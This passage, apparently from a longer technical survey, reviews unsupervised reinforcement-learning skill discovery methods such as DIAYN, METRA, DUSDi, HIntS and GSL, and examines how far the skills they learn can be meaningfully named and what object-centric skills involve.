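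With eight codes, $p(z)$ is 1/8. The reward, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0 when the discriminator gives the true code its chance probability of 1/8, 1.39 when it gives it 1/2, and 2.08 when it gives it 1. The average reward never exceeds the mutual information, and equals it when the discriminator's probabilities are correct.

Suppose that each of the eight skills goes to its own spot on a line and stays there, and that the discriminator can always tell the spots apart. Then $H(Z \mid S) = 0$ and

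$$I(S;Z) = \log 8 - 0 \approx 2.08 \text{ nats},$$

which is the highest possible value with eight codes. It makes no difference whether neighbouring spots are a millimetre or ten metres apart, because distance does not appear in the formula. A robot that leans by eight slightly different amounts scores as well as one that walks to eight different rooms. Someone watching the leaning robot might think it had only one skill.

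*Diversity is All You Need* notes this problem and tries to counter it by also rewarding the agent for acting randomly. Random actions make each skill wander, so skills that are close together overlap and the discriminator makes mistakes. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway and learned skills that left it for a large room, where they had space to separate. But the reward stops pushing skills apart once they no longer overlap. If each skill wanders by a centimetre, skills a metre apart are as easy to distinguish as skills ten metres apart.

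The bonus for randomness also makes skills score slightly higher when they divide the states along natural boundaries. On a simple grid, the best solution without the bonus divides the cells evenly among the skills, and a split into top and bottom halves scores as well as a split into left and right. With the bonus, short borders score better, because a skill has to act less randomly next to a border to avoid crossing it. The shortest borders often run through bottleneck states such as doorways. For two skills sharing a 10-by-10 grid, however, the border lowers the score by only about 0.07 nats in total, according to the paper's formula.

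So the objective allows meaningful skills but does not require them. The paper describes skills for running, flipping and falling over on Half Cheetah, and for walking along curved paths on Ant, a simulated four-legged body. Other researchers mostly got skills that hold a pose, as in the Half Cheetah comparison. Moving and holding a pose can score equally well, so which one the agent learns depends largely on which is easier to learn.

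Researchers can influence which skills an agent learns by limiting the discriminator's input. In one navigation experiment, the input was only the position of Ant's centre of mass, so the discriminator could distinguish skills only by where they moved the body. Such skills are easy to describe, but the description follows from the input the researchers chose. Some objectives similarly build in a distinction between objects by assigning one code to each.

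### Tying difference to distance

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, changed the objective so that larger differences earn more. Their method learns a function $\phi$ that maps each state to a point in the same space as the codes. It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^\top z\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le \|x - y\|,$$

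where $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the first and last states of the episode. The agent earns reward for moving through the code space in the direction of $z$. The constraint, called a Lipschitz constraint, keeps $\phi$ from making two states look further apart than they are. If the state is a position in metres and $z$ has length 1, a skill that ends a millimetre from its start can score at most 0.001, while one that ends ten metres away can score 10.

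On Ant, the method learned continuous skills that travelled far in almost every direction, whereas most earlier methods learned static postures unless researchers restricted the methods' inputs. When the method used 16 separate codes instead of continuous ones, the researchers sorted the resulting skills themselves and counted five for moving around, six for rotating, three for posing and two for flipping. A set of skills can therefore be much more varied and still include some without an obvious purpose.

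Distance between states also depends on how the researchers describe the state. If a body moves ten metres and bends a joint by one radian, the movement contributes more to the distance when position is measured in metres, but the bend contributes more when it is measured in kilometres. Park and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the state variables, but acknowledge that the shape of the reachable region still affects which skills appear. They also warn that the constraint may not be meaningful for camera images, where a small movement can change many pixels.

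Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced this distance with the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to another. This number is the same whether the agent receives coordinates or images. In place of mutual information they used the Wasserstein dependency measure, which also compares how states and codes occur together with how they would occur if they were unrelated, but takes into account how far apart the states are. In practice the agent's reward at each step is

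$$(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t))^\top z, \quad \text{with} \quad \|\phi(s) - \phi(s')\| \le 1$$

for any two states one step apart. To score well, a skill has to keep going somewhere that takes a long time to reach.

METRA was the only compared method that learned varied ways of moving around for a simulated quadruped and a humanoid from images alone. The researchers had coloured the floor so that the agent could tell where it was. Each code also has a usable definition. To send the agent from state $s$ towards a goal $g$, researchers compute the direction from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$ and use it as the code. This worked better than the alternatives on all five goal-reaching tasks, which is good evidence that the codes predict where the agent will go.

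### What distance leaves out

The number of steps between two states is a poor measure of how important the change is. Under METRA, if a robot's finger is already on a light switch, turning on the light takes one step and earns a reward of at most 1, while walking for 200 steps across an empty floor can earn up to 200. Park and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that distances in $\phi$ are the same in both directions and so can't exceed the number of steps in the shorter direction. Breaking a vase might take five steps and be impossible to undo, but the distance in $\phi$ would still be at most five, even though a person would probably consider the broken vase the most important thing that happened.

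The distance an agent travels also reveals little about how it moves. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) trained METRA on a simulated cheetah using only images as input, and the cheetah flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. The label "travels left" would correctly describe where such a skill goes, but most readers of that label would not expect the cheetah to get there by rolling.

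Even a label for the direction may apply only under the conditions where someone checked it. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) started METRA agents away from their training start position and found that the same code no longer produced consistent paths, because the policy had learned to depend on the agent's absolute position. They also found that a code's path changed during training, as option-critic's options did. Their method, GenDa, addresses the dependence on position by giving the policy a version of the state that leaves out much of what $\phi$ already captures.

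Adding a task reward can remove the differences between skills. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (Rho, Garg and colleagues, 2025) combined METRA's reward with a reward for getting a four-legged robot past obstacles. In the leaping task, some codes at first produced strong jumps and others weak ones. The share of random codes that cleared the gap rose from 43% after 3,000 training updates to 97% after 10,000. For crawling, it rose from 20% to 60%. The researchers call this "positive collapse" because a robot that succeeds with almost any code is easier to use. But the code is then less useful for predicting what the robot will do, and a label such as "weak jump", given to a code early in training, would no longer be accurate.

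Newer objectives define difference in other ways. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025), for example, rewards each skill for visiting regions at very different rates from the other skills. This should spread the skills out, but a region that only one skill visits may not be one that people have a name for.

### Names that come before training and names that come after

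When researchers name a skill after discovering it, the name is a hypothesis about what the agent learned. They can also train a skill to fit a name chosen in advance, as in NEXUS. The name may then be accurate, but it is little evidence of which distinctions the agent would have made on its own.

Researchers often name skills informally after an agent has discovered them. *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) reports skills such as standing, rolling and somersaulting, which the researchers identified by watching them. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), on a system for coaching people in a driving task, says that an algorithm may divide driving into skills without giving any way to interpret them. The researchers therefore sorted people's descriptions of driving into groups, each representing a skill, and then matched the groups to stretches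 of driving, so the vocabulary came from people.

#### Human feedback

Hussonnois and colleagues use human feedback to train skills that fit named categories. A network learns from the labeller's choices to predict the category of each 25-step stretch of behaviour. Part of each skill's code specifies a category, and the agent earns extra reward depending on how clearly the network recognises that category in its behaviour. Other rewards encourage exploration and differences between skills in the same category.

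The program that stood in for the labeller supplied up to 1,400 labels per run. It calculated them from the reward functions of standard tasks such as running or flipping, so those functions determined what counted as meaningful. When the program labelled randomly chosen stretches of behaviour, only 15% of those from a four-legged body and 2% of those from a one-legged hopper fell into a relevant category. These figures depend on a short list of categories and on the program's thresholds, but they suggest that little of an agent's varied behaviour may match the names people have in mind. Using the network to help choose which stretches to label raised the share above 50% for every body.

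The researchers also ran one test with human labels, in a two-dimensional navigation task with four target areas. They provided 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes, and the resulting skills looked similar to those trained with the program's labels. The human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time, partly because people often accepted paths that ended just outside the target area, while the program rejected them. If a program and a person disagree this often about which area a dot moved towards, they might disagree more about whether a body is running or stumbling. The labellers also knew the task and the categories in advance, so the test does not show what a newcomer would see in the skills.

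#### Scores from foundation models

Yang and colleagues let foundation models do the judging. Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score for the state the agent reaches:

$$r = f(s')\,(\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z.$$

The score $f(s')$ is 1 if the state fits a description and a smaller number, usually 0, otherwise. When the agent receives coordinates and joint angles, a language model writes the scoring function. For the cheetah, it wrote a check for whether the body had tilted by more than 90 degrees. When the agent receives images, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, checks whether the current image is closer to a phrase such as "stands normally" or "flips over".

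With image observations, the cheetah flipped far less under FoG than under METRA while covering about as much ground. For a four-legged agent, scoring undesirable states 0 brought flips below 20%, but the agent hardly left its starting point. Raising that score to 0.1 eliminated the flips and let it explore. When the researchers trained the cheetah both to stay upright and to avoid the area on the right, it learned only to stay upright.

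The score does not depend on the code, so "stays upright" describes all the skills and does not distinguish one from another. The differences between the skills still come from METRA, and names for individual skills would mostly describe directions.

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid to be "twisted" and showed ten people random videos of FoG's skills paired with random videos of METRA's. Asked which looked more twisted, people chose FoG 90% of the time. In a second test, with a humanoid held upright by a string, 70% of participants thought FoG's skills looked more like running. If that means seven people out of ten, random choices would produce a result at least that high about 17% of the time, so the evidence for "running" is weak. The result for "twisted" is more convincing, but participants were given the word. Their choices show that it fits FoG's skills better than METRA's,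 but not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

#### Labels from a language model

*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to naming options after discovery. Its system explores until one of a set of facts about the world changes, then learns an option that reproduces the change. In an office grid, the four facts are whether the agent has coffee, has mail, has delivered the coffee and has delivered the mail. A language model receives the previous label and the facts before and after the option runs, and returns a new label. If the agent had coffee before and had delivered it afterwards, the label is "act(coffee, office)".

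The designers chose the facts, and the prompt allows only three starting points and three endpoints, so there are at most nine possible labels. The language model is not given the agent's path, so its label describes only the change the option makes. The label would be the same whether the agent walked straight to the office or wandered around first.

The paper tests whether the labels are useful. When a new option gets the same label as a stored one, the agent reuses the stored behaviour. In the office grid, this helped it learn new tasks faster than an earlier system without the labels. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the model gave the same label to two options for moving from the right ladder to the middle ladder, one with a key in hand and one without, so the agent could use one behaviour for both. This is reasonable evidence that the labels group options with interchangeable behaviour.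 The paper reports no check of the labels by people, so we don't know whether a person watching the game would divide the behaviour in the same places.

### How people read unlabelled skills

The most direct test of whether learned skills are meaningful would be to show them to people who have not seen any labels and ask them to describe the skills or predict what the agent will do next. Such studies seem to be very rare, if any exist.

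The closest studies address a slightly different question. In *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021), people used a joystick to steer a robot arm through movements it had learned without demonstrations. They had to anticipate what the arm would do, so the study partly tested how well they could predict its movements. The arm had also learned unexpected behaviours, such as pushing objects off the table, which the researchers believe confused people and contributed to their mixed opinions of the system. For *SkillComposer* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 people about a robot-programming system and asked whether its learned skills were meaningful. But the participants had written the instructions in ordinary language, so they already knew what they had asked the robot to do.

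A proper test would be easy to set up. Researchers could train eight skills, show people a few videos of each under a neutral symbol, and then ask them to match new videos, from new starting positions, to the symbols. The mutual information between the true code and people's answers could be compared directly with the discriminator's score. If four of the skills moved forward and four moved backward, and people could see only that difference, their answers would carry $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. A perfect discriminator would get 2.08, so people would miss two-thirds of the information that distinguishes the skills. A second group could try the same task using only the first group's written descriptions, which would show whether people can put the differences they see into words.

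## How agents learn skills tied to particular objects

People often describe behaviour by what happens to objects, as in "she opened the drawer" or "he hit the ball". Skills trained only to differ from one another may not fit such descriptions, so some methods build objects into the training. These methods usually start from a state that researchers have already divided into state factors, $s = (s^1, \dots, s^N)$. In a ball game, one factor might hold the ball's position and velocity, and another the paddle's position.

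A skill can be object-centric in at least three senses:

- A single-object skill changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. If the code $z^i$ controls factor $i$, the distribution of $s^i$ depends on $z^i$ and the distribution of every other factor does not.
- An interaction skill makes one object affect another. At the moment it succeeds, predicting what object $b$ does next requires knowing about object $a$, so $P(s_b' \mid s_a, s_b)$ differs from $P(s_b' \mid s_b)$.
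- An object-frame skill is a movement described relative to an object. If someone moves the object 30 centimetres to the left, the whole movement shifts 30 centimetres to the left.

A behaviour can fit one of these definitions without fitting the others. A gripper circling above a cup may be carrying out an object-frame skill without changing the cup. A robot driving in a nail makes the hammer and nail interact, but it changes both of them.

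### Skills that change one object

*Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent learning to control a car's speed, steering and headlights. Changing an ordinary skill code may change all three, so the agent can't easily turn on the headlights while staying on course. The paper's method, DUSDi, splits the code into components $z = (z^1, \dots, z^N)$, one for each factor. Each component takes one of $k$ values, and the agent acts on all of them at once.

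Training resembles *Diversity is All You Need*, but every component has two discriminators:

1. The program picks a value for each component at random, and the agent acts according to $\pi(a \mid s, z)$.
2. One discriminator receives only factor $i$ and guesses the value of $z^i$.
3. The other discriminator receives every factor except $i$, written $s^{\neg i}$, and also guesses $z^i$.
4. The agent earns more reward when factor $i$ reveals $z^i$ and less when the other factors reveal it.

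The reward is

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log q(z^i \mid s^i) - \lambda \log q(z^i \mid s^{\neg i})\right],$$

which approximates the objective $\sum_i I(S^i;Z^i) - \lambda I(S^{\neg i};Z^i)$. This is the mutual information objective from the previous section applied to one factor at a time, with a penalty for side effects.

Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in every experiment, so the penalty for disturbing other objects is mild. A component with five possible values contributes $0 - 0.1 \times \log(1/5) \approx 0.16$ to the reward if its own factor reveals the value perfectly and the other factors reveal nothing. It contributes 0 if the other factors also reveal the value perfectly, and about −1.45 if no factor reveals anything. Losing control of the right object therefore lowers the reward ten times as much as completely disturbing the others, so an agent that can control its object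 only by pushing everything around will still do so.

The researchers keep $\lambda$ below 1 because some side effects are unavoidable. An agent can't move a computer mouse without moving its hand, and a heavy penalty might teach it not to move the mouse at all. The penalty is also only as reliable as the discriminator network, so the agent isn't penalized for side effects that the network fails to detect. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a strict bound on their objective would require overestimating the side effects, whereas the discriminator underestimates them.

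#### Testing whether each component affects only its own factor

The researchers directly tested the property they trained for, separately from any task reward. They ran the trained policy for 100,000 steps, picking a new random code every 50 steps, and recorded which codes went with which states. The program draws the components of each code independently, so a consistent association between a component and a factor of the state reflects the component's influence. They then calculated three scores. Disentanglement is high when each component affects a single factor, completeness is high when only one component affects each factor, and informativeness is high when the code predicts which states the agent will visit.

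The comparison agent used the same split code but trained on the ordinary objective, $I(S;Z)$, applied to the whole state. The test covered three environments, with three training runs in each. In 2D Gunner, a point moves around a plane, collects ammunition and shoots at targets. In Multi-Particle, one controller moves ten particles, each of which can interact with only one of ten stations. In iGibson, a simulated household robot drives around a room, looks at things and switches appliances on and off with a remote control.

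| Environment | Disentanglement, DUSDi | Disentanglement, comparison | Informativeness, DUSDi | Informativeness, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Gunner | 0.864 | 0.016 | 0.897 | 0.821 |
| Multi-Particle | 0.705 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| iGibson | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.854 | 0.752 |

The informativeness scores are close, so the comparison agent's codes also predicted where it would go. But each component of its code affected many factors, so a person could not have labelled one "ammunition" and another "position". Splitting the code divided up the behaviour only when the agent was also trained with the factor-by-factor reward.

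The scores depend on how the researchers divided the state into factors. In iGibson, all the electric appliances form one factor, so the score doesn't show whether a component tied to that factor affects the television without also affecting the lamp. Hu and colleagues also left the robot's joints out of the skill objective, so a component could change the robot's posture in any way without a penalty and still count as affecting only the appliances.

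The split code made the skills more useful. Three components with five values each give 125 possible codes, but if the factors are independent, an agent can learn the effect of every value in five trials by changing all three components at once. Hu and colleagues compared DUSDi with eight other methods on 13 tasks, where a higher-level policy chose a new code every 50 steps. DUSDi beat *Diversity is All You Need* on all of them and METRA on most. On the tasks that involved only moving a simulated walking body around, it performed about as well as the earlier methods. Better task scores are a reason to use these skills but weak evidence that each one affects a single object, since a higher-level policy can learn to work around side effects.

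#### Distance, side effects and newer methods

Like the reward in *Diversity is All You Need*, DUSDi's reward ignores how far apart the resulting states are. In *SUSD*, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) address this by giving each factor a separate code and rewarding distance within each factor, as METRA does for the whole state. They also weight the factors with a curiosity-based rule so that the agent does not spend all its effort on whatever is easiest to move. The researchers still divide the state into factors themselves.

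*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) notes that earlier methods for reaching subgoals on particular variables, or for causing particular interactions, did not penalise changes to other variables. An agent trained to make coffee could knock over the toaster every time and still count as having a coffee skill. *Focused Skill Discovery* adds a penalty for such changes and reports three times the coverage of the state space, along with fewer harmful side effects in later tasks whose goals were incompletely specified. Side effects also matter for interpretation, because a person told that a skill "makes coffee" will assume that it leaves the toaster undamaged.

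Designers can also treat each factor differently. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* assigns a separate skill discovery algorithm to each factor of a four-legged robot's state and adds rules based on the symmetry of its body. The learned skills worked on a real robot without further training, and the paper describes them as human-interpretable. Much of that interpretability probably comes from the designers' choice of factors.

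### Skills that make objects interact

In *SkiLD*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) define each skill by which factors of the environment interact, because an agent could learn to move a hammer anywhere and a nail anywhere without ever hitting the nail. They argue that an agent rewarded for reaching varied states in a house full of objects will mostly move itself around, since its own position is the easiest thing to vary. In their slides, they say that skills from earlier diversity methods "are not semantically meaningful".

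A method that rewards interactions must first recognise them. One approach adapts a test for time series that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. The test compares two predictions of a series $b$, one from the past of $b$ alone and the other from the past of both $a$ and $b$. If including $a$ makes the predictions significantly better, $a$ is said to Granger-cause $b$.

#### The Granger test on a paddle and a ball

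*Granger-Causal Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Chuck, Black and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a method called Hierarchy of Interaction Skills (HIntS). A later version of the paper, *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023), renames the method COInS. The main example is a version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball at a wall of blocks.

HIntS trains two networks to predict the ball's next state $s_b'$. The passive model $f(s_b' \mid s_b)$ receives only the ball's current state, and the active model $g(s_b' \mid s_a, s_b)$ receives the paddle's state as well. A time step counts as an interaction if

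$$g(s_b' \mid s_a, s_b) > 1 - \epsilon_{\text{act}} \quad \text{and} \quad f(s_b' \mid s_b) < \epsilon_{\text{pas}},$$

where the two thresholds $\epsilon$ are small numbers that allow for randomness in the environment. In other words, the active model must have predicted what happened and the passive model must have missed it.

| What the ball does | Passive model | Active model | Paddle interaction? |
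|---|---|---|---|
| Flies through empty space | Right | Right | No |
| Bounces off the paddle | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| Bounces off a block | Wrong | Wrong | No |

The ball's motion changes sharply when it hits a block, so a method that looked only for sudden changes would also count the hit as an interaction. HIntS rejects it because the paddle's position doesn't help predict the change.

The original Granger test measures how useful $a$ is on average over all time steps. That works poorly here because a randomly moving paddle hits the ball only about once in a thousand steps. HIntS instead decides whether the paddle affects the ball by adding up the active model's advantage only at the steps that count as interactions.

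Granger causality is not the same as causation, and Chuck and colleagues describe when the two can differ. The paddle has to move independently of the ball while the agent collects data. If a skilled player always got the paddle under the ball in time, the ball's position alone would predict the bounce, and the paddle would seem irrelevant. HIntS avoids this by moving the paddle to random positions. The test also considers only pairs of objects, so if two objects carry much of the same information, it may identify the wrong one as the cause.

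#### Building a chain of skills

HIntS uses the test to decide which object to learn to control next. In Breakout, this goes as follows:

1. The agent takes random actions until the test finds that actions affect the paddle. It then learns to move the paddle to any chosen horizontal position, which takes roughly 10,000 steps.
2. The agent sends the paddle to random positions. After about 80,000 more steps, the test finds that the paddle affects the ball.
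3. HIntS compares the ball's state after each interaction with the passive model's prediction. The ball's velocity differs and its position does not, so the new skill's goals are velocities. The agent has seen four of them, one for each direction in which the ball can leave the paddle.
4. The agent learns to produce a chosen velocity by choosing positions for the paddle. The skill ends when an interaction gives the ball the chosen velocity.

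The resulting option has a termination condition that a person can easily describe, such as "stop when the ball has bounced off the paddle to the upper left". The researchers gave the agent the list of objects and each object's features, but they did not tell it to control the paddle before the ball, or that a bounce changes the ball's velocity and not its position.

Chuck and colleagues measured how often the final skill sent the ball in the requested direction. It succeeded 99.5% of the time after about a million steps of training. The skill already played Breakout well after fewer than 100,000 steps, when it succeeded only about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a paddle that returned every ball in a random direction. At that stage, a high game score was evidence that the agent could keep the ball in play, but almost no evidence about whether it could control where the ball went.

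The chain stopped at the ball, even though the ball affects the blocks. Each of the 100 blocks is a separate factor, and the ball hits any particular one too rarely for the test to detect the effect. Treating all the blocks as one class might solve this. The absence of a block skill shows only that the data on each block were sparse.

#### How accurate is the interaction detector?

The simulator records every real bounce, so the researchers could check the detector against those records. They trained one version without distance information and another that gave extra weight to hard-to-predict steps when the paddle and ball were close.

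| Training | Missed bounces | False alarms per step |
|---|---|---|
| Without the distance hint | 7% | 0.0024 |
| With the distance hint | 0.3% | 0.000022 |

At a false alarm rate of 0.0024, 1,000 steps of random play contain about one real bounce and 2.4 false alarms, so only about 28% of the detected interactions would be real. With the hint, which in effect tells the system that objects usually interact when they are near each other, about 98% would be real. A label such as "paddle hits ball" is therefore much more trustworthy with the hint.

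*Hypothesis-Driven Skill Discovery for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced HIntS's predecessor, HyPE, which relied more heavily on such knowledge. HyPE detects interactions using physical rules about closeness and abrupt changes in motion, and learns a fixed set of separate skills instead of one skill with adjustable goals. These rules suit Breakout, where a version of HyPE scored 95 after five million steps and an agent without a hierarchy scored 86 after the same number. HIntS scored 83 after far less training.

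The rules worked less well when a robot arm had to push a block across a table to a target. The table was divided into 25 squares, 15 of which carried a penalty. Because a block can move by any amount, HyPE counted almost any movement as a success, and it often pushed the block into penalty squares or off the table. It averaged −90, while a robot that never touched the block would get −30. Most of the other methods learned to leave the block alone and scored about −30. HIntS did better, averaging −21.6.

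Chuck and colleagues again measured control directly. The gripper skill reached positions to within half a centimetre, and the block skill moved the block to within one centimetre of its goal. The learned goals for the block left out its height, because the gripper could push the block but not lift it. The block skill did not take the penalty squares into account, so the block sometimes slipped into one. The skill can accurately be described as moving the block to a given position, but not as moving it there safely.

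#### Learning interactions from images

HIntS starts from a list of objects and their positions. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead starts from camera images. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, and this one learns objects and interactions together:

1. A vision network that other researchers have already trained converts each image into a grid of features.
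2. A method called slot attention groups these features into a fixed number of slots, ideally one for each object.
3. The model divides each slot into properties that stay constant, such as colour and shape, and properties that change, such as position and velocity.
4. For each time step, the model infers an interaction graph $G_t$, which has an edge between two objects if they are affecting each other.

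The model assumes that an object's changing properties $d^i$ follow

$$d^i_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t, c^i, a_t) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t, d^j_t, c^j),$$

leaving out random noise. Here $c^i$ holds the constant properties, $a_t$ is the action and $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ is the set of objects interacting with object $i$. The sum plays the same role as the gap between HIntS's active and passive models, since it covers whatever the object would not have done on its own.

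The interaction graphs then serve as subgoals. To move a kettle to the stove, the higher-level policy first selects an edge between the arm and the kettle, then one between the kettle and the stovetop. A lower-level policy acts to create each edge. This sequence is easy to follow, but an edge records only that two objects interact, so the graph has an edge between the arm and the kettle whether the arm grasps the kettle or knocks it over.

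The paper tests the graphs directly in Sprites-World, an environment of simple coloured shapes where the true interactions are known. It counts the edges that differ between the learned graph and the true one. The learned graphs were consistently more accurate than graphs inferred from a network's attention weights, including for new combinations of objects. This is evidence that the edges correspond to real interactions among simple shapes. For the robot experiments, the paper reports success rates instead of graph accuracy.

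In Libero, a set of simulated household tasks, the full system succeeded 81% of the time on single tasks. Success fell to 63% when the researchers replaced the learned graph with one that connected every object to every other, and to 58% when they removed the hierarchy. It fell to 64% when they started from recordings of random actions instead of recordings made by pretrained policies, so the system relies on earlier agents having produced useful interactions.

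The agent also did better than most alternatives on tasks that combined skills in new ways. In a simulated kitchen, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 65% for EIT, an object-centric method without a world model, and 59% for DreamerV3, a world model that does not separate objects. But on pushing and switching tasks with new combinations of object properties, it scored 91%, while the general-purpose method TD-MPC2 scored 95%.

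#### Emphasising the moment of contact

The newest work, *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026), shows that an agent can benefit from focusing on interactions without learning to detect them. The agent learns to reach goals, such as moving an air hockey puck to a given position. It learns a score, $E(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)$, that is high when taking action $a$ in state $s$ tends to lead to goal $g$. It learns this score by distinguishing states that came later in the same trajectory from states drawn at random.

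A puck follows one rule while sliding freely and another while the paddle is hitting it. Most later states in a trajectory come from the free sliding, so the agent gets little practice at predicting what contact does. The researchers' method, interaction-weighted resampling, picks the state $k$ steps ahead with a probability proportional to

$$w_k = \epsilon + \exp\left(-\frac{|d_{t+k} - c|}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

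where $d_{t+k}$ is the distance between paddle and puck at that step and $c$ is a rough contact distance that the researchers choose. The setting $\sigma$ controls how sharply the weight falls away from $c$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every state possible. This rule replaces HIntS's learned detector with something close to HyPE's rule about closeness.

Across simulated tasks, the method improved results by about 20% on average over the best earlier method. The gains were largest where useful contact was rare. In a pick-and-place task, success rose from 31% to 57%. In a pushing task, where random movements sometimes succeed, the method's success rate was 73%, slightly below the best alternative's 75%. On a real air hockey table, the robot hit 12 of 20 goals, compared with 5 of 20 for the best alternative. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in either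 direction would occur about one time in twenty.

Based on watching the robot, Shen and colleagues attribute the real-world result to more consistent contact and harder upward hits. Counting the contacts would test this explanation more directly than the success rate does, because a policy could also hit more goals by aiming better with the same number of contacts.

### Skills in an object's own coordinates

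"Press the button" means the same thing wherever the button is, but a robot trained on positions in the room may treat each location as a new problem. *Generalizable Hierarchical Skill Learning via Object-Centric Representation* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) solves this by recording movements relative to the object. Its system, GSL, learns by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error, so its skills show how to represent behaviour around objects but not which skills a reinforcement learning agent would discover.

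Training proceeds in five steps:

1. The researchers supply a list of skill names. In simulation, the skills were pressing, picking, screwing and lifting.
2. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, cuts each demonstration into stretches. It labels each stretch either as moving through free space or with a skill from the list and a description of the object, such as "red button on the table". The system can flag uncertain cases for a person to check.
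3. Other pretrained models find the object in the camera images and produce a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to it. With depth measurements, the mask becomes a set of points in three dimensions, $P$.
4. The system picks a random point $t$ on the object and subtracts it from both the object's points and the gripper's path $\tau$, giving $P_c = P - t$ and $\tau_c = \tau - t$.
5. A network learns to produce the path $\tau_c$ from the skill name and the points $P_c$.

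Suppose a button is 50 centimetres in front of the robot and the gripper pauses 5 centimetres above it. In the object's coordinates, the pause is 5 centimetres above the origin. If the button is later 80 centimetres away, the network receives the same input and produces the same path. The system then adds the button's new position to that path before moving the arm. A separate motion planner carries the gripper from one object to the next, so the skill covers only movement near the object.

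The team trained GSL on ten simulated manipulation tasks from GemBench with three demonstrations per task, compared with 100 per task for the seven other systems they tested. When the objects in these tasks were moved to new positions, GSL succeeded 98.0% of the time and the best alternative 97.6%. On 22 tasks that GSL had not trained on, it averaged 82.3%, while the next best systems, 3D-LOTUS++ and BridgeVLA, averaged 66.8% and 58.9%.

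Removing parts of the system shows that it depends heavily on object coordinates. On five tasks, the full system succeeded 83% of the time. Success fell to 12% without the shift into object coordinates, and to 37% when the skill included the approach through free space. These results support the claim that the lower-level network learned "a movement relative to this object." This description also applied to some new objects, since pressing, which GSL learned on buttons, turned on a lamp in half of the attempts.

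GSL has trouble identifying individual drawers. Its segmentation model often marked the whole cabinet as one object, so the lower-level network had to work out which drawer to pull. GSL never succeeded at two of the unseen drawer tasks, while an older system succeeded at one of them 82% of the time. On a real robot, giving GSL correct masks by hand raised its success rate by 20 percentage points when preparing tea and by 30 points when taking a hammer from a drawer. A skill labelled "open the drawer" can therefore fail because the system has attached it to the wrong object, even if the movement would have been right.

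Zhao and colleagues measure task success but not side effects. Because the lower-level network receives only the points of one object, nearby objects cannot influence the path it produces, but the arm can still affect them, for instance by knocking over a cup outside the network's input. Similarly, HIntS's ball skill takes only the paddle and the ball as input, yet it breaks blocks whenever the ball hits them. DUSDi instead lets the policy use the whole state and penalises it for changing the wrong factors. "This skill is about the button" can thus mean that the skill responds only to the button or that it changes only the button, and testing one doesn't establish the other.

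### What researchers supply and what training discovers

These methods differ widely in how much of the object-centred description was there from the start.

| Method | Researchers supply | Training discovers |
|---|---|---|
| DUSDi (Hu and colleagues) | State factors, with a code for each | What each value of a code does to its factor |
| SUSD (Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah) | State factors, with a code for each | Behaviour for each code, and how much weight each factor gets |
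| HyPE (*Hypothesis-Driven Skill Discovery for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*) | Rules about closeness and abrupt changes in motion | A chain of objects to control, and a separate policy for each effect |
| HIntS (Chuck and colleagues) | Object positions and other features, and a hint about distance | When objects interact, which features change, and the order in which to control objects |
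| SkiLD (Wang and colleagues) | State factors | Which factors interact, and behaviour that makes them do so |
| Interactive world model (*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*) | A pretrained vision network and recordings from pretrained policies | Object slots, interaction graphs and policies that produce them |
| Interaction-weighted resampling (Shen and colleagues) | State factors and a rough contact distance | How to reach goals for an object through contact |
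| GSL (Zhao and colleagues) | Demonstrations, skill names, and pretrained models for labels and masks | The movement for each skill name and object shape |

DUSDi's components correspond to factors because the researchers wrote the reward that way, although the agent still had to learn what it could do to each factor. HIntS provides better evidence of discovery when it selects the ball's velocity, because the researchers supplied both position and velocity, and the data determined which became the goal.

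Researchers can also supply more structure to get a particular behaviour. When Hu and colleagues restricted a robot to the area near a whiteboard, it learned various ways of wiping the board, which would otherwise have been extremely hard to learn.

Learning from images instead of supplied object positions removes one piece of human input but usually requires a pretrained network. Hu and colleagues tried this in Multi-Particle by first training an encoder to extract separate factors from 64-by-64-pixel images. DUSDi then did about as well on two tasks as it had with the true positions. They report task rewards for this version but not disentanglement scores, so it is unclear whether each skill component still controlled a single particle.

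## What object-centric skills reveal about an agent's abstractions

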